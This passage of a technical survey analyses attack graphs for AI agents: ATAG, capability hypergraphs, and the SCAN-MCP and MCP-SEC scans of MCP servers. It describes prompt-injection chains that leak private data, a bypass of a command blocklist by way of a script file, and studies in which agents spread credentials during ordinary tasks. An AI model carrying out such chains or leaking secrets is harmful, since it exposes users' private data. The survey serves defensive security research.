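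In the graph, the final data leak requires all three of these earlier results: prompt injection of the orchestrator, miscategorization by the categorizer, and the leak of instructions. The listing procedure follows only one of them at a time. Applied to the printed rules, it yields four paths with two to five steps each. All four are parts of a single attack, and none contains every step the attack needs. They have the same score because they end at the same goal. The trip planner has only one path, so neither application tests the ranking.

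The multiplication also counts shared steps repeatedly. The orchestrator's injection contributes directly to the data leak and again through the other two results, so its score enters the product four times. A score of 0.8 would contribute 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. An attack whose steps share a cause therefore looks less likely than it is. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) offers a better treatment of probability, compiling Datalog rules about an agent's tool calls into a graph with probabilities.

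Loops are another difficulty. In their 2006 paper on attack graphs, Ou and colleagues describe two rules that can feed each other. An attacker who can run code on a machine can change its files, and an attacker who can change the files can plant a program that runs code. MulVAL computes each fact only once, so its calculation ends, but the loop remains in the graph. ATAG's listing procedure, as published, doesn't check whether a path has already visited a goal, so it would follow such a loop forever. The printed rules contain no loops, but agents that write files and read them back could easily create one.

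ATAG also scores individual agents by multiplying the number of links an agent has by the success rate of attacks on its model. This is a rough measure of impact because it ignores what the agent can do. For example, an agent that can send email gets no more weight than one that can only sort it.

### Evidence from the two applications

Gandhi and colleagues correctly conclude that ATAG "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths". However, they had designed and carried out these attacks themselves and wrote the rules to describe them, with one set for the misinformation attack and another for the data leak. Recovering the same attacks shows that the facts and rules fit together, but not that the method can find an attack its users don't already know about. The test was also small, with two applications and eight agents, all on GPT-4o-mini.

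ATAG's rules also describe particular attacks, such as malicious link injection, whereas MulVAL's describe general methods of attack. A new kind of attack may therefore require a new rule in ATAG as well as a new record.

Ou and colleagues looked for unknown routes by adding imaginary flaws to MulVAL's facts, one or two at a time, and having MulVAL check whether an attacker could then violate the security policy. Gandhi and colleagues report no such experiment.

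*An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that logical attack graph tools have traditionally relied on experts to write their rules, and instead extracts Datalog-style rules from written reports of attacks. This could reduce the labor, but the rules would still cover only the kinds of attack steps that someone has reported.

The printed rules are weakest on how hostile text enters an agent and what the agent can then do with its tools. They allow injection to begin only at an agent that receives the user's request. In the trip planner, the hidden text enters through content that flows from the internet to the research agent, and this flow is the only fact that no rule uses. In the email responder, the paths start at the orchestrator, although the hostile text comes from the mailbox that the fetcher reads. An input filter on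 the orchestrator would remove every path from the graph, but the fetcher would still read the hostile email.

None of ATAG's printed rules use `execCode`, the fact that lists an agent's tools, and neither application's description includes it. The drafter leaked data by searching the mailbox, but the graph would still show the leak if the developer removed the drafter's search tool. ATAG also has no facts for credentials, so it cannot represent an agent that acts through a colleague's account.

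The printed rules would derive almost nothing for the GitHub case, because every rule after the first requires data to pass from one agent to another, and the GitHub attack involved only one agent with several tools. Developers can add rules to ATAG, as Gandhi and colleagues invite them to do, but an auditor of a single agent would have to write most of the rules needed.

### Why plain edges are not enough

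The email responder's final rule requires several earlier results together, but ATAG loses this requirement when it turns the graph into a list of paths. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) builds its model around such conjunctive preconditions. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

The model describes a system by its capabilities, such as reading issues or writing to a public repository. In an ordinary graph of capabilities, an edge from u to v means that u alone is enough to obtain v. A capability hypergraph replaces these edges with hyperedges. Each hyperedge (S, T) links a set S of preconditions to a set T of effects, and the effects follow only when every member of S is present. The GitHub case needs three hyperedges:

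```
{read issues}                   -> {injected agent}
{injected agent, read private}  -> {private text}
{private text, write public}    -> {leak}
```

Ordinary edges cannot express the second and third of these. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together give v, but neither does alone. A matching graph could not have a route to v from either u₁ or u₂. But any route from the pair has to start at one of them, so the graph could not have a route from the pair either. With only ordinary edges, an analyst must either include an edge from "write public" to "leak", which would flag every agent that can open a pull request, or leave it out, which would hide the attack.

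One way around this is to add a node that means "has both", as MulVAL does with its AND nodes. Spera acknowledges that graphs can express joint conditions this way, and the claim applies only to graphs in which every node is a real capability.

### Computing the closure

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that the system can eventually obtain from A. The computation starts with C₀ = A and repeats

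Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {all effects of hyperedges whose preconditions are in Cᵢ}

until nothing changes. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F. In the GitHub case, F contains only the leak, and the agent starts with three capabilities. The first round adds the injected agent, the second the private text, and the third the leak. Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks it:

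| Capability removed | What the closure adds | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | Injected agent, private text, leak | Yes |
| Read issues | Nothing | No |
| Read private repositories | Injected agent | No |
| Write to public repository | Injected agent, private text | No |

The rows also show how far each attack gets. Without write access, the attacker still controls an agent that has read private files, so adding another way to send data out would complete the attack. An auditor can find such nearly complete attacks by looking for hyperedges with exactly one missing precondition.

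The program keeps a count of unreached preconditions for each hyperedge, so it doesn't need to recheck every hyperedge in each round. When it reaches a capability, it subtracts one from the count of each hyperedge that requires that capability. When a count reaches zero, the program marks that hyperedge's effects as reached. With n capabilities, m hyperedges and at most k preconditions per hyperedge, the running time is O(n + mk), so it grows in proportion to the size of the description.

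### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. In the GitHub case, one set contains the abilities to read issues and private repositories, and the other contains only the ability to write in public. A leak is possible only when the two sets are combined. Spera's proof uses three nodes: u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f that requires both.

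An organization that approves MCP servers one at a time, then lets employees connect any approved servers they like, can run into this problem. Checking the servers in pairs would not be enough either because, as the table shows, every pair of the three GitHub capabilities is safe. The organization has to compute the closure for the whole combination and recompute it whenever someone adds a tool.

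The paper presents the theorem as the first formal proof of its kind, but Spera says the effect "is not a new mathematical observation". Security researchers have studied for decades how people gain privileges by combining permissions. Willison's lethal trifecta covers one dangerous combination, whereas Spera's model handles any combination the analyst can state as hyperedges.

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. The three GitHub capabilities form such a set. An organization with the full list of minimal unsafe sets could check a new combination of tools by seeing whether the combination contains one of them. But the list can be very long. If a leak has ten preconditions and either of two tools can supply each one, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets.

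Testing whether a given set is minimal is easy. A program computes the closure once for the whole set and once with each member removed, which takes four runs for the GitHub case, one for each row of the table. Spera wrongly claims that this test is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. Listing all the minimal sets is difficult simply because there can be so many.

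The paper's theorem that adding capabilities has diminishing returns is also wrong. Diminishing returns would mean that a capability adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the three-node example, adding u₁ to an empty set enlarges the closure by one, but then adding u₂ enlarges it by two, because f follows as well. Spera's guarantee for choosing capabilities one by one depends on this theorem, so it fails too. Neither mistake affects the closure computation or the theorem about unions.

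### How often tasks have joint conditions

Spera gives the example of a joint condition in which a travel assistant can book a flight only after it has both found the best price and checked the visa requirements. Spera also measured how common joint conditions are in 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. At least one joint condition appeared in 42.6% of the sequences (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench).

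The result suggests that a model with only plain edges would misrepresent many real tool chains, but because these were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, it doesn't show how many attack paths depend on joint conditions. For ToolBench, an automatic rule inferred the conditions from the sequences. Two people labeled a tenth of that sample by hand and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). Spera planned to repeat the measurement on two more benchmarks, with reference labels from other researchers, but the paper gives no results for them.

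Spera also compared methods for planning tool calls. On sequences with joint conditions and realistic delays, a simple workflow planner took a step before all its preconditions held in 38.2% of cases, and a planner based on plain edges did so in 21.4%. The hypergraph planner never did, but Spera notes that this follows from its definition, since the planner can't take a step until every precondition is present. The result therefore only confirms that the program works as intended.

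### The same model in Datalog

A capability hypergraph is equivalent to a Datalog program without variables, known as propositional Datalog. Each hyperedge with one effect becomes one rule, and a hyperedge with several effects becomes several rules. For instance, the last GitHub hyperedge becomes:

```
leak :- private_text, write_public.
```

The translation also works in reverse, and the closure is exactly the set of facts that the Datalog program derives. Spera notes the correspondence with van Emden and Kowalski's 1976 result that applying rules of this kind repeatedly yields everything that logically follows from them.

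Because the two notations are equivalent, they have the same limits. Neither can express that an agent loses a capability or that a step requires something to be absent, so a rule that restricts an agent to one repository per session is as awkward in a hypergraph as in MulVAL. Deciding whether a forbidden capability can be derived is P-complete in both, which means that one computer can solve the problem efficiently, but dividing the work among many processors probably won't make it dramatically faster.

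Database methods also apply here. Some trace which sets of starting facts lead to a conclusion. When that conclusion is a forbidden capability, these are the minimal unsafe sets. Other methods update a stored result after a small change, so adding a tool doesn't always require recomputing everything.

MulVAL already had most of this, including rules that require several conditions at once. Ou and colleagues also showed in 2005 that the number of derivable facts, and therefore the work of deriving them, grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Spera's main additions are the application to agents and the focus on which sets of capabilities are safe to combine.

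MulVAL's notation is more powerful than a hypergraph in one respect, because its rules have variables. A single rule for publishing data covers every combination of data and public place. A hypergraph needs a separate hyperedge for each combination, so ten private repositories and three public ones would require 30 hyperedges.

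## How the search scales with the number of tools

Computing a closure is cheap, but it yields only a list of what the attacker can reach. An auditor who learns that a leak is possible will usually want to know how it could happen, and finding that out can cost far more. The work divides into three jobs:

- Deciding whether a goal is reachable: the closure computation answers this.
- Building the graph: the program also records every step that leads to each condition.
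- Listing the paths: the program writes out every complete route from the attacker's starting point to the goal.

Listing every attack path takes more computation than building the graph because paths share steps. Suppose an agent has ten tools that read outside content, ten that read private data and ten that send data out, and any tool in one group can lead to any tool in the next. The graph has 30 nodes and 200 edges, but it contains 1,000 paths. Each further step, with ten more tools to choose from, adds 10 nodes and 100 edges to the graph but multiplies the number of paths by ten. Deciding whether a leak is possible is easier still, because the search only needs to find one path.

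### Results from computer networks

In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues measured the size and build time of graphs of whole states. In the version that Longstaff and Wing reprint, the first test network had two target machines and four kinds of attack. Each state took 91 bits to record, which allowed 2⁹¹ possible states, but the attacker could reach only 101 of them, and the program finished in about five seconds. They then added two machines, four kinds of attack and several new flaws. The number of reachable states rose to 6,190, and the attack graph, with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, took two hours to build. Model checking took five minutes of that, and they attributed the rest to their own graph-building code. Better code would have saved much of the two hours, but the number of reachable states would still have grown about sixtyfold.

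The monotonicity assumption of Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, also from 2002, avoids these states. Their algorithm marks individual conditions, and its running time is at most proportional to |A|²·|E|, where |A| is the number of conditions and |E| the number of possible attack steps. Ou and colleagues estimate that both numbers grow with the square of the number of machines N, which gives N⁶. Under this conservative upper bound, doubling the number of machines could make the analysis take 64 times as long. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik expected to handle tens or hundreds of machines, and worked through an example with three by hand. In 2005, Lippmann and Ingols could find no system that had analyzed more than 20 machines, although large organizations needed to analyze 10,000 to 100,000.

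Ou and colleagues brought the bound down to roughly N² in 2006. Their argument depends on how many ways a program can fill in the variables of a rule. The most demanding rule in MulVAL connects two machines: if the attacker controls one and the network lets it contact another, the attacker can contact the other too. With N choices for each machine, there are at most N² cases to try, and each successful case adds one step to the graph. The size of the graph therefore also grows no faster than N². (The same reasoning applies to agents. A rule that names three tools at once has at most 64,000 cases for an agent with 40 tools, which is a small job for a computer.)

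Ou and colleagues' measurements roughly agree with the theory. On simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, the time to build the graph grew somewhat faster than N² but slower than N³ in the worst case, and the largest graphs nearly filled the test computer's one gigabyte of memory. Sheyner's tool took about 15 minutes to build a graph with 10 million edges for ten machines with five flaws each. The two tools ran on different computers, so the exact difference in speed is not very informative, but the running time of Sheyner's tool clearly grew exponentially.

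Listing the attack paths still took a lot of computation. An earlier version of MulVAL printed them one by one, and Ou and colleagues ran into exponential growth when they used it on a real network of only 20 machines. The new version avoided the problem by producing a graph instead of a list.

Later work has not removed these limits. *Scalable Security Model Generation and Analysis Using k-importance Measures* (2013) notes that even compact graphs, including logical attack graphs, have an exponential number of possible paths to evaluate. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) used much better hardware to return to graphs of whole states. Their network had 150 computers, a fifth of which had a flaw. Its graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges and took up 13.5 gigabytes. Two computers in a cluster, with 40 processors each, built the graph in 137 seconds but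 spent about half of that time combining their results. Three or four computers took longer because there was more to combine, so the cluster's main benefit was memory. Li and Hale add that logical graphs of large networks can still overwhelm a single computer, even though they grow polynomially.

There is less evidence about how the search scales for agents. ATAG lists paths one at a time, and its two test applications are too small to show how it scales.

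Choosing the best repair is hard even with a finished graph. Sheyner and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of attack types whose removal would stop the intruder is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also give a fast procedure that removes attack types one at a time until the goal is out of reach, but the set it finds may be larger than necessary. In *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, Ammann, Pamula and colleagues kept the computation polynomial by tracking only "good" attack paths. An analyst may then choose a worse repair, which they regard as unavoidable when handling large networks.

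### Whether every combination needs checking

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) argues that defenders must consider how tools on different servers combine, as well as each tool and server separately. This does not necessarily require an auditor to check every possible combination of tools, which would be infeasible for most agents. The table shows the number of combinations, and the number of possible chains if any tool can follow any other and no tool appears twice.

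| Tools | Combinations of tools | Ordered pairs | Chains of two to four tools | Chains of any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 90 | 5,850 | 9.9 million |
| 20 | About 1 million | 380 | 123,500 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 1,560 | About 2.3 million | 2.2 × 10⁴⁸ |

For a single agent with known tools, one closure computation over the full set is enough. Under monotonicity, an extra tool can only add to what the attacker can reach, so if the agent is safe with all 40 tools, it is also safe with any subset of them. The search can become harder when an organization wants to know which combinations of tools its employees can safely connect, because the number of minimal unsafe sets can grow exponentially with the number of tools.

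But many useful agents will fail when tested with all their tools, and the auditor then needs to see the chains. A common compromise is to judge the tools in pairs, connect the pairs into chains, and stop at a fixed length. With a limit of four tools, the number of chains grows at most with the fourth power of the number of tools, which is steep but not exponential. Network researchers used similar limits early on. Lippmann and Ingols describe a 2002 system from MIT that analyzed a 17-machine network in under 90 seconds with its search limited to a depth of three.

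This trade-off can miss attacks that need a longer chain. It can also miss attacks with a joint condition, where two tools must each supply something to a third, because those two tools may not fit in a single chain.

### How SCAN-MCP builds and filters chains

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, used this compromise to search more than 10,000 public MCP servers. Their system, SCAN-MCP, starts from each server's source code and works as follows:

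1. It finds the code behind each tool. A server may register a tool's name in one file and define the function that does the work in another. A language model proposes a match, and ordinary code checks it against the source. SCAN-MCP then extracts the function together with the local functions it calls, but does not look inside outside libraries.
2. It describes each tool. A language model writes a summary and lists the tool's sources and sinks. Each gets a type from a fixed list, such as "file read" or "command execution", and the model has to cite the code that supports it.
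3. It links the tools. For every ordered pair on the same server, the model judges whether the output or side effects of tool A could feed tool B, perhaps through a file or a database record. It also judges whether A could create a condition that B needs. Zha and colleagues call these relations dataflow and enablement.
4. It connects the links into chains and filters them.
5. It drafts a test for each remaining chain, consisting of a sequence of calls, their inputs, and an effect that someone could observe, such as a new file.

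Zha and colleagues call the result of the last step a reported finding. It becomes a confirmed finding only if an analyst reproduces the predicted effect in an isolated virtual machine.

The filtering uses six rules, which they call gates:

- Gate 1: every link has at least one of the two relations.
- Gate 2: the first tool has a source of an untrusted type.
- Gate 3: the last tool has a sink that can affect the server or expose something to the network.
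- Gate 4: the links form a connected path that visits no tool twice.
- Gate 5: at least one link is a dataflow.
- Gate 6: the path has at most three links, and therefore at most four tools.

Ordinary code applies these gates, so the same links and types always yield the same chains. The links and types still depend on a language model's judgment, and the model uses only the tools' names and summaries to identify links. It processes the tools' code together only after they form a chain.

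One of the confirmed chains involves a server with two tools, one that writes files and one that runs commands. The command tool blocks a list of dangerous commands, but it checks only the text of the command it receives, so an attacker can use the first tool to save a forbidden command in a script and the second to run the script.

Another chain uses three tools of a widely used browser server. The agent opens a page the attacker controls, clicks its file-selection button and uploads a private file from the computer. The server's vendor initially said this was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handles upload paths.

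### Results on 10,121 servers

Zha and colleagues collected servers from GitHub and four online directories between April and July 2025. After removing duplicates, dead links and servers without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP could not match 9,654 of the tools (10.7%) to their code, so it left them out.

The search produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned chains of tools and the rest single tools. Some reports overlap, and when Zha and colleagues grouped the chains that shared a code version, final tool and type of flaw, 6,848 groups remained. They caution that the reports don't show how common real vulnerabilities are.

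Analysts checked the 150 reports that SCAN-MCP made on a random sample of 100 servers, drawn in proportion to the directories and programming languages in the collection. They confirmed 124 reports (83%), including 19 of the 20 that were chains. With so few chains, the true rate for chains could plausibly be as low as about 76%. It could be lower still because the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and chains on the same server may resemble each other.

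The analysts then tested whether the chains were necessary. For each of the 19, they restored the same clean starting state and called only the last tool, with the same privileges. They also tried repeated and encoded inputs. The predicted effect never occurred, although it had occurred in all 19 cases when they ran the whole chain. This is good evidence that the earlier tools mattered. The comparison strengthens the study because a scanner could easily report a "chain" whose last tool is dangerous by itself.

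Four other methods found far fewer chains on the same servers. The code analyzer Semgrep and scanners from Tencent and Cisco reported none, mainly because they examine tools one at a time. The language model that SCAN-MCP uses for its reasoning reported eight chains when given the raw code without the rest of the pipeline. Analysts confirmed six, all of which SCAN-MCP had also found. The full pipeline found roughly three times as many chains as the model alone.

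### Time and cost

Matching tools to their code took about 10.1 seconds per tool on one computer running ten tasks at once, and cost about $0.007 per tool in language model fees. Total time grew almost linearly up to 5,000 tools, the most that Zha and colleagues timed. They estimate that matching all 90,200 tools would take 10.5 days and cost $631. They give no total for the later steps or for the analysts' time.

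Zha and colleagues measured how long it took and how much it cost to judge links and chains on a server with 22 tools. Each link took 0.44 seconds and cost about $0.0004, so judging all 462 ordered pairs of tools would take under four minutes and cost about 19 cents. Each chain took 1.23 seconds and cost $0.0015. They consider this manageable because most servers have fewer than ten tools and therefore at most 72 pairs.

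Judging chains could become expensive on large servers. At the same rates, judging the 2,450 pairs on a server with 50 tools would take 18 minutes and cost about a dollar. But if every pair were linked, there would be about 5.6 million chains of two to four tools, and judging all of them would take 80 days and cost roughly $8,500. On the 100 sampled servers, however, the model rejected 79% of the links it judged. If a server kept a random fifth of its links, fewer than 1% of its possible four-tool chains would remain. Rejecting links early therefore matters at least as much as limiting chain length for keeping the search affordable, but when the model rejects a real link, the results omit every chain that uses it.

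### Chains that SCAN-MCP can miss

Nobody knows how many exploitable chains the 100 servers contain, so SCAN-MCP's recall (the share of real chains it finds) is unknown. Zha and colleagues checked the links the model kept and found about 98% of them correct, but they did not estimate how many real links it rejected.

SCAN-MCP misses some real chains. Besides the six gates, it has filters that require evidence in the code for each source and sink and that reject badly formed tests. When Zha and colleagues switched these filters off, chain reports rose from 20 to 96 and confirmed chains from 19 to 27. The filters had removed eight real chains, or 30% of those now known, and finding them meant checking 76 more reports. That may be worthwhile when auditing a single important agent, but not when scanning thousands of servers.

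They did not repeat the experiment without the six gates, so the effect of the four-tool limit is untested. Across the whole collection, 40.5% of the reported chains had two tools, 33.7% had three and 25.8% had four. The share falls slowly and is still large at four tools, which suggests that a higher limit would produce many more reports, some of them probably real. But a longer chain has more links that can be wrong, and only three of the 20 sampled chains had four tools, so there is little evidence on how reliable even the four-tool reports are.

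Gate 5 requires a dataflow link, but Zha and colleagues label 3% of the reported chains, and one of the 20 in the sample, as having only enablement links. They do not explain this mismatch.

The sample of 20 chain reports included none from servers with at least 50 tools, although those servers produced 30.9% of all chain reports, or about 2,600. The success rate of 19 in 20 therefore comes only from smaller servers, where the search is easiest. The sampled chains also came only from servers written in Python or TypeScript.

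SCAN-MCP searches only for chains within a single server. If a user connects five servers with 20 tools each, 8,000 of the 9,900 ordered pairs of tools span two servers. Zha and colleagues leave cross-server chains to future work because servers can share information in ways that are hard to trace, such as through files, web requests or credentials.

Zha and colleagues assume an attacker who can invoke the tools, directly or through ordinary prompts, and in the tests the analysts called the tools themselves. This is the most important limit for an audit of prompt injection, because a confirmed chain shows that the calls have the predicted effect, but not that a model would make them after reading a malicious web page. The chain may also lack the step in which the malicious text reaches the agent. In the script example, the attacker's input enters as an argument to the file-writing tool, so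 an agent would first have to read the instructions somewhere else, quite possibly through another server.

### Counting tools for each stage of a leak

Zhao and colleagues study that kind of attack directly, without producing a long list of chains. Their system, MCP-SEC, sorts tools by the stage of a data leak they could serve. Its three labels, external ingestion, privacy access and network access, closely match the untrusted content, private data and public sink labels of toxic flow analysis. Lippmann and Ingols suggested in 2005 that grouping similar machines would make network graphs smaller, and labels like these do much the same for tools.

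The collection contained 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. A language model first labeled each tool from its description, and three reviewers checked the labels, which left 5,666 potentially risky tools. MCP-SEC then had an agent in the code editor Cursor try each of these tools, and the reviewers checked the logs to see whether the tool really did what its label implied. In all, 1,062 tools (8.7%) passed, spread over 370 servers:

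| Stage | Tools that could serve it |
|---|---|
| External ingestion | 487 |
| Privacy access | 406 |
| Network access | 190 |

The tool counts for each stage add up to slightly more than 1,062 because 19 tools could serve more than one stage. There are about 37.6 million ways to pick one tool for each stage, but the work grew only with the number of tools. The automated part took 255 hours, or about 75 seconds per tool, and the manual checks took another 214 hours.

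Only two servers had tools for all three stages. This is probably an undercount, since about 30% of the servers needed account tokens that were hard to get, and others needed complicated setups or didn't run reliably. Even so, the result suggests that most leaks involving all three stages would need tools from several servers, and SCAN-MCP leaves out such chains. The two sets of results don't conflict, because many of SCAN-MCP's chains run commands or misuse files and need no separate tool for bringing in hostile text.

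Counting is a weak measure because having a tool for every stage doesn't guarantee a working chain. Zhao and colleagues tested only ten chains. For nine, they chose popular tools for each stage and combined them at random across servers, while the tenth used a single server. Each chain began with malicious text that an agent in Cursor would read during an ordinary request, and the agent could act without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The best chain worked eight times. The one that never worked combined tools for scraping web pages, reading work plans and naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues believe the model was reluctant to use such unrelated tools together.

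This complicates the choice between the two approaches. SCAN-MCP discards pairs of tools with no plausible connection, so it could miss attacks in which malicious text merely tells the agent what to do next. If models rarely follow such instructions between unrelated tools, SCAN-MCP misses fewer working attacks than it appears to, but a single failed chain is weak evidence that they rarely do.

The choice of model made a larger difference. Zhao and colleagues tested one chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. They ran it with several models in five programs, using three wordings of the malicious text. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never leaked the file in 75 attempts each, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked it in most of theirs. The tools were the same each time, so an attack graph built from the tools alone would have contained the same path for all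 four models.

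## Why an agent's steps are not certain

In a classical attack graph, an edge means that a step works whenever its preconditions hold. If a server runs a program with a known flaw and the attacker can reach that server, the attacker gets in, and could get in again the next day. (Some network attacks fail at random, but analysts can usually ignore this.) A step that depends on a language model's decision may fail even when its preconditions hold, so a classical attack graph cannot easily represent a path that two models never follow and two others usually do.

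### How a language model breaks the classical edge

An agent given the same input twice can make different tool calls, because its model writes one token at a time and normally draws each token at random from the likelier candidates. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even at zero, hosted models may answer slightly differently from run to run. None of the ten tool chains that Zhao and colleagues tested worked every time.

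Success also depends on the wording of the injected text and on everything else in the conversation. A classical precondition is a short fact, such as a version number, but an agent's decision can change with the developer's instructions, the user's request or any earlier tool result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two automated ways of searching for effective wording. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, one succeeded 45.2% of the time and the other 24.1%. Texts tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An analyst could in principle include the whole conversation in the precondition, but that would mean returning to graphs of whole states, and there are far more possible conversations than any computer could list.

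Attackers adapt and retry. A classical edge doesn't need to account for retries because the first attempt works. After a failed attempt on an agent, the attacker may only need to send another email, which can be worded differently. When Hofer and colleagues searched for wording directly against GPT-5, the average success rate was about 5%, but it was 30% on a separate measure that allows four attempts.

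A software update in a computer network typically fixes a few flaws and leaves most other edges unchanged. An agent's decisions all pass through one model, so replacing the model changes every edge that depends on it, sometimes making some easier to exploit and others harder. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but scored between two earlier Claude models on tests of coding and computer-use safety. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus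 5 or better on every injection test reported, but refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model compared. An update like this could leave paths that start from a web page unchanged and make paths that start from a malicious user easier.

The model behind an agent can change without an update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that when certain safety classifiers flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in roughly half of the coding runs in one injection benchmark. It did not visibly affect the results there, but an auditor who intends to test one model may be collecting results from both.

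An attacker can also lose capabilities it has gained, which violates the monotonicity assumption. A user may approve one email and reject the next. An administrator may revoke an access token halfway through a task. A long-running agent may drop or summarize the early part of its conversation, which can remove the injected instruction or the private text. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the default mode now includes a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous, so a tool may be available for one call and blocked for the next. Because the classifier can make mistakes, losing a capability is as uncertain as using it.

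### MCPHunt: leaks with no attacker

An agent can also move secrets along an attack path when nobody is attacking. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as migrating a project or writing a status report, and measured how often passwords and keys ended up in a new place. The agents had eight trustworthy MCP servers, including ones for files, a database, a browser and a shell. Li and colleagues planted fake credentials in the workspace and searched the arguments of later tool calls for the same strings. A match means the agent read a secret in one place and wrote it, or tried to write it, in another.

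The study tested five models on 147 tasks, in up to seven versions of the workspace, for a total of 3,615 runs. Many of these were controls, and the main rates come from 387 runs per model in three versions of the workspace.

An agent told to "copy everything" in a folder can't leave out the keys without disobeying the user. Li and colleagues therefore counted a policy violation only when the task called for something, such as a report, summary or script, that the agent could have produced without the raw secret. On this measure, GPT-5.2 spread credentials in 11.5% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 13.5%, Gemini-3.1-Pro in 27.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 36.5% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 41.3%. MiniMax-M2.7 also completed the most tasks, so completing more tasks did not mean spreading credentials less often.

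The differences between pathways were larger. These are the rates for GPT-5.4, with 39 runs per pathway in the first column and 18 to 39 in the second:

| Where the secret went | All spread | Policy violations only |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to file, database or knowledge store | 74.4% | 66.7% |
| Through several systems in a row | 46.2% | 12.5% |
| File to file | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Database to file or knowledge store | 28.2% | 15.2% |
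| Configuration to script | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Version history to file | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| File or database to shell command | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| File to document | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Secret met by chance during other work | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The range from 0% to 74.4% includes copying that the task required. The highest rate for policy violations alone was 66.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that web pages have such high rates because they mix credentials with ordinary content. An agent can query a database for names and skip the column with the keys, but it has to filter a web page itself.

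In a statistical model of the policy violations, the pathway alone accounted for 62.2% of the full model's explanatory power, and the choice of language model alone for 32.0%. This supports the idea behind attack graphs, that the way a system's parts connect matters a great deal. But the exact split depends on which pathways and models the researchers picked. The shares would have been different with five equally strong models, or with five as weak as the small open models in some injection tests.

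The rates differed even between closely related models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had the same overall rate on only three of the nine pathways. On the pathway from configuration to script, GPT-5.2 spread a credential in one of 39 runs and GPT-5.4 in eight.

Li and colleagues ran each task only once per model and setting, so they did not measure how much chance alone affects the outcome. They did run 108 tasks twice with GPT-5.4, using the same instructions but a different set of fake credentials each time. Credentials spread in at least one run for 31 of the tasks, and in only one run for 12 of those 31. Either the characters in a fake password affected the agent's behavior or the runs differed by chance, and a precondition such as "the agent can read the file" accounts for neither possibility.

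The rates include matches that are not serious leaks. The planted values include an administrator's email address, which GPT-5.4 copied into a status report in all three runs of one task. Most of the destinations were inside the workspace, so a match doesn't mean that anything reached an outsider. The search can also miss leaks because it finds only exact copies of a credential or a long part of one. A language model reviewed 150 runs that had seemed clean and flagged 12, four for fragments of a secret and eight for naming what kind of secret existed or where it was.

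### What prompts and guards changed

In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues found that better instructions greatly reduced GPT-5.4's rate of policy violations. The rate was 13.9% with no extra instructions, 8.1% with a general reminder about privacy, 1.4% with specific rules for removing secrets and 0.3% with detailed guidance and examples. The model completed about as many tasks as before. The other two models tested this way improved less. With the detailed guidance, spread of all kinds fell from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. The general reminder did not help DeepSeek. A few sentences in a prompt can therefore change an edge's probability about as much as switching models can, and the change would not appear in the tool descriptions or permissions.

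Li and colleagues also tested a guard that blocks a tool call when it contains a secret the agent read earlier. In 39 pairs of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web-page pathway, the guard blocked 49 attempts to write, and the share of runs in which a secret got through fell from 79.5% to 51.3%. This is only a pilot, because the two sets of runs used slightly different versions of the test code and Li and colleagues withdrew an earlier, much stronger claim about the guard. It does show how an agent can lose a capability in practice, since the agent could write to a file but was then blocked from writing that particular text. A monotonic graph would wrongly ignore the blocked calls, but its conclusion that the secret can get out would have been right in just over half of the runs with the guard.

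### Using figures from tests without an attacker

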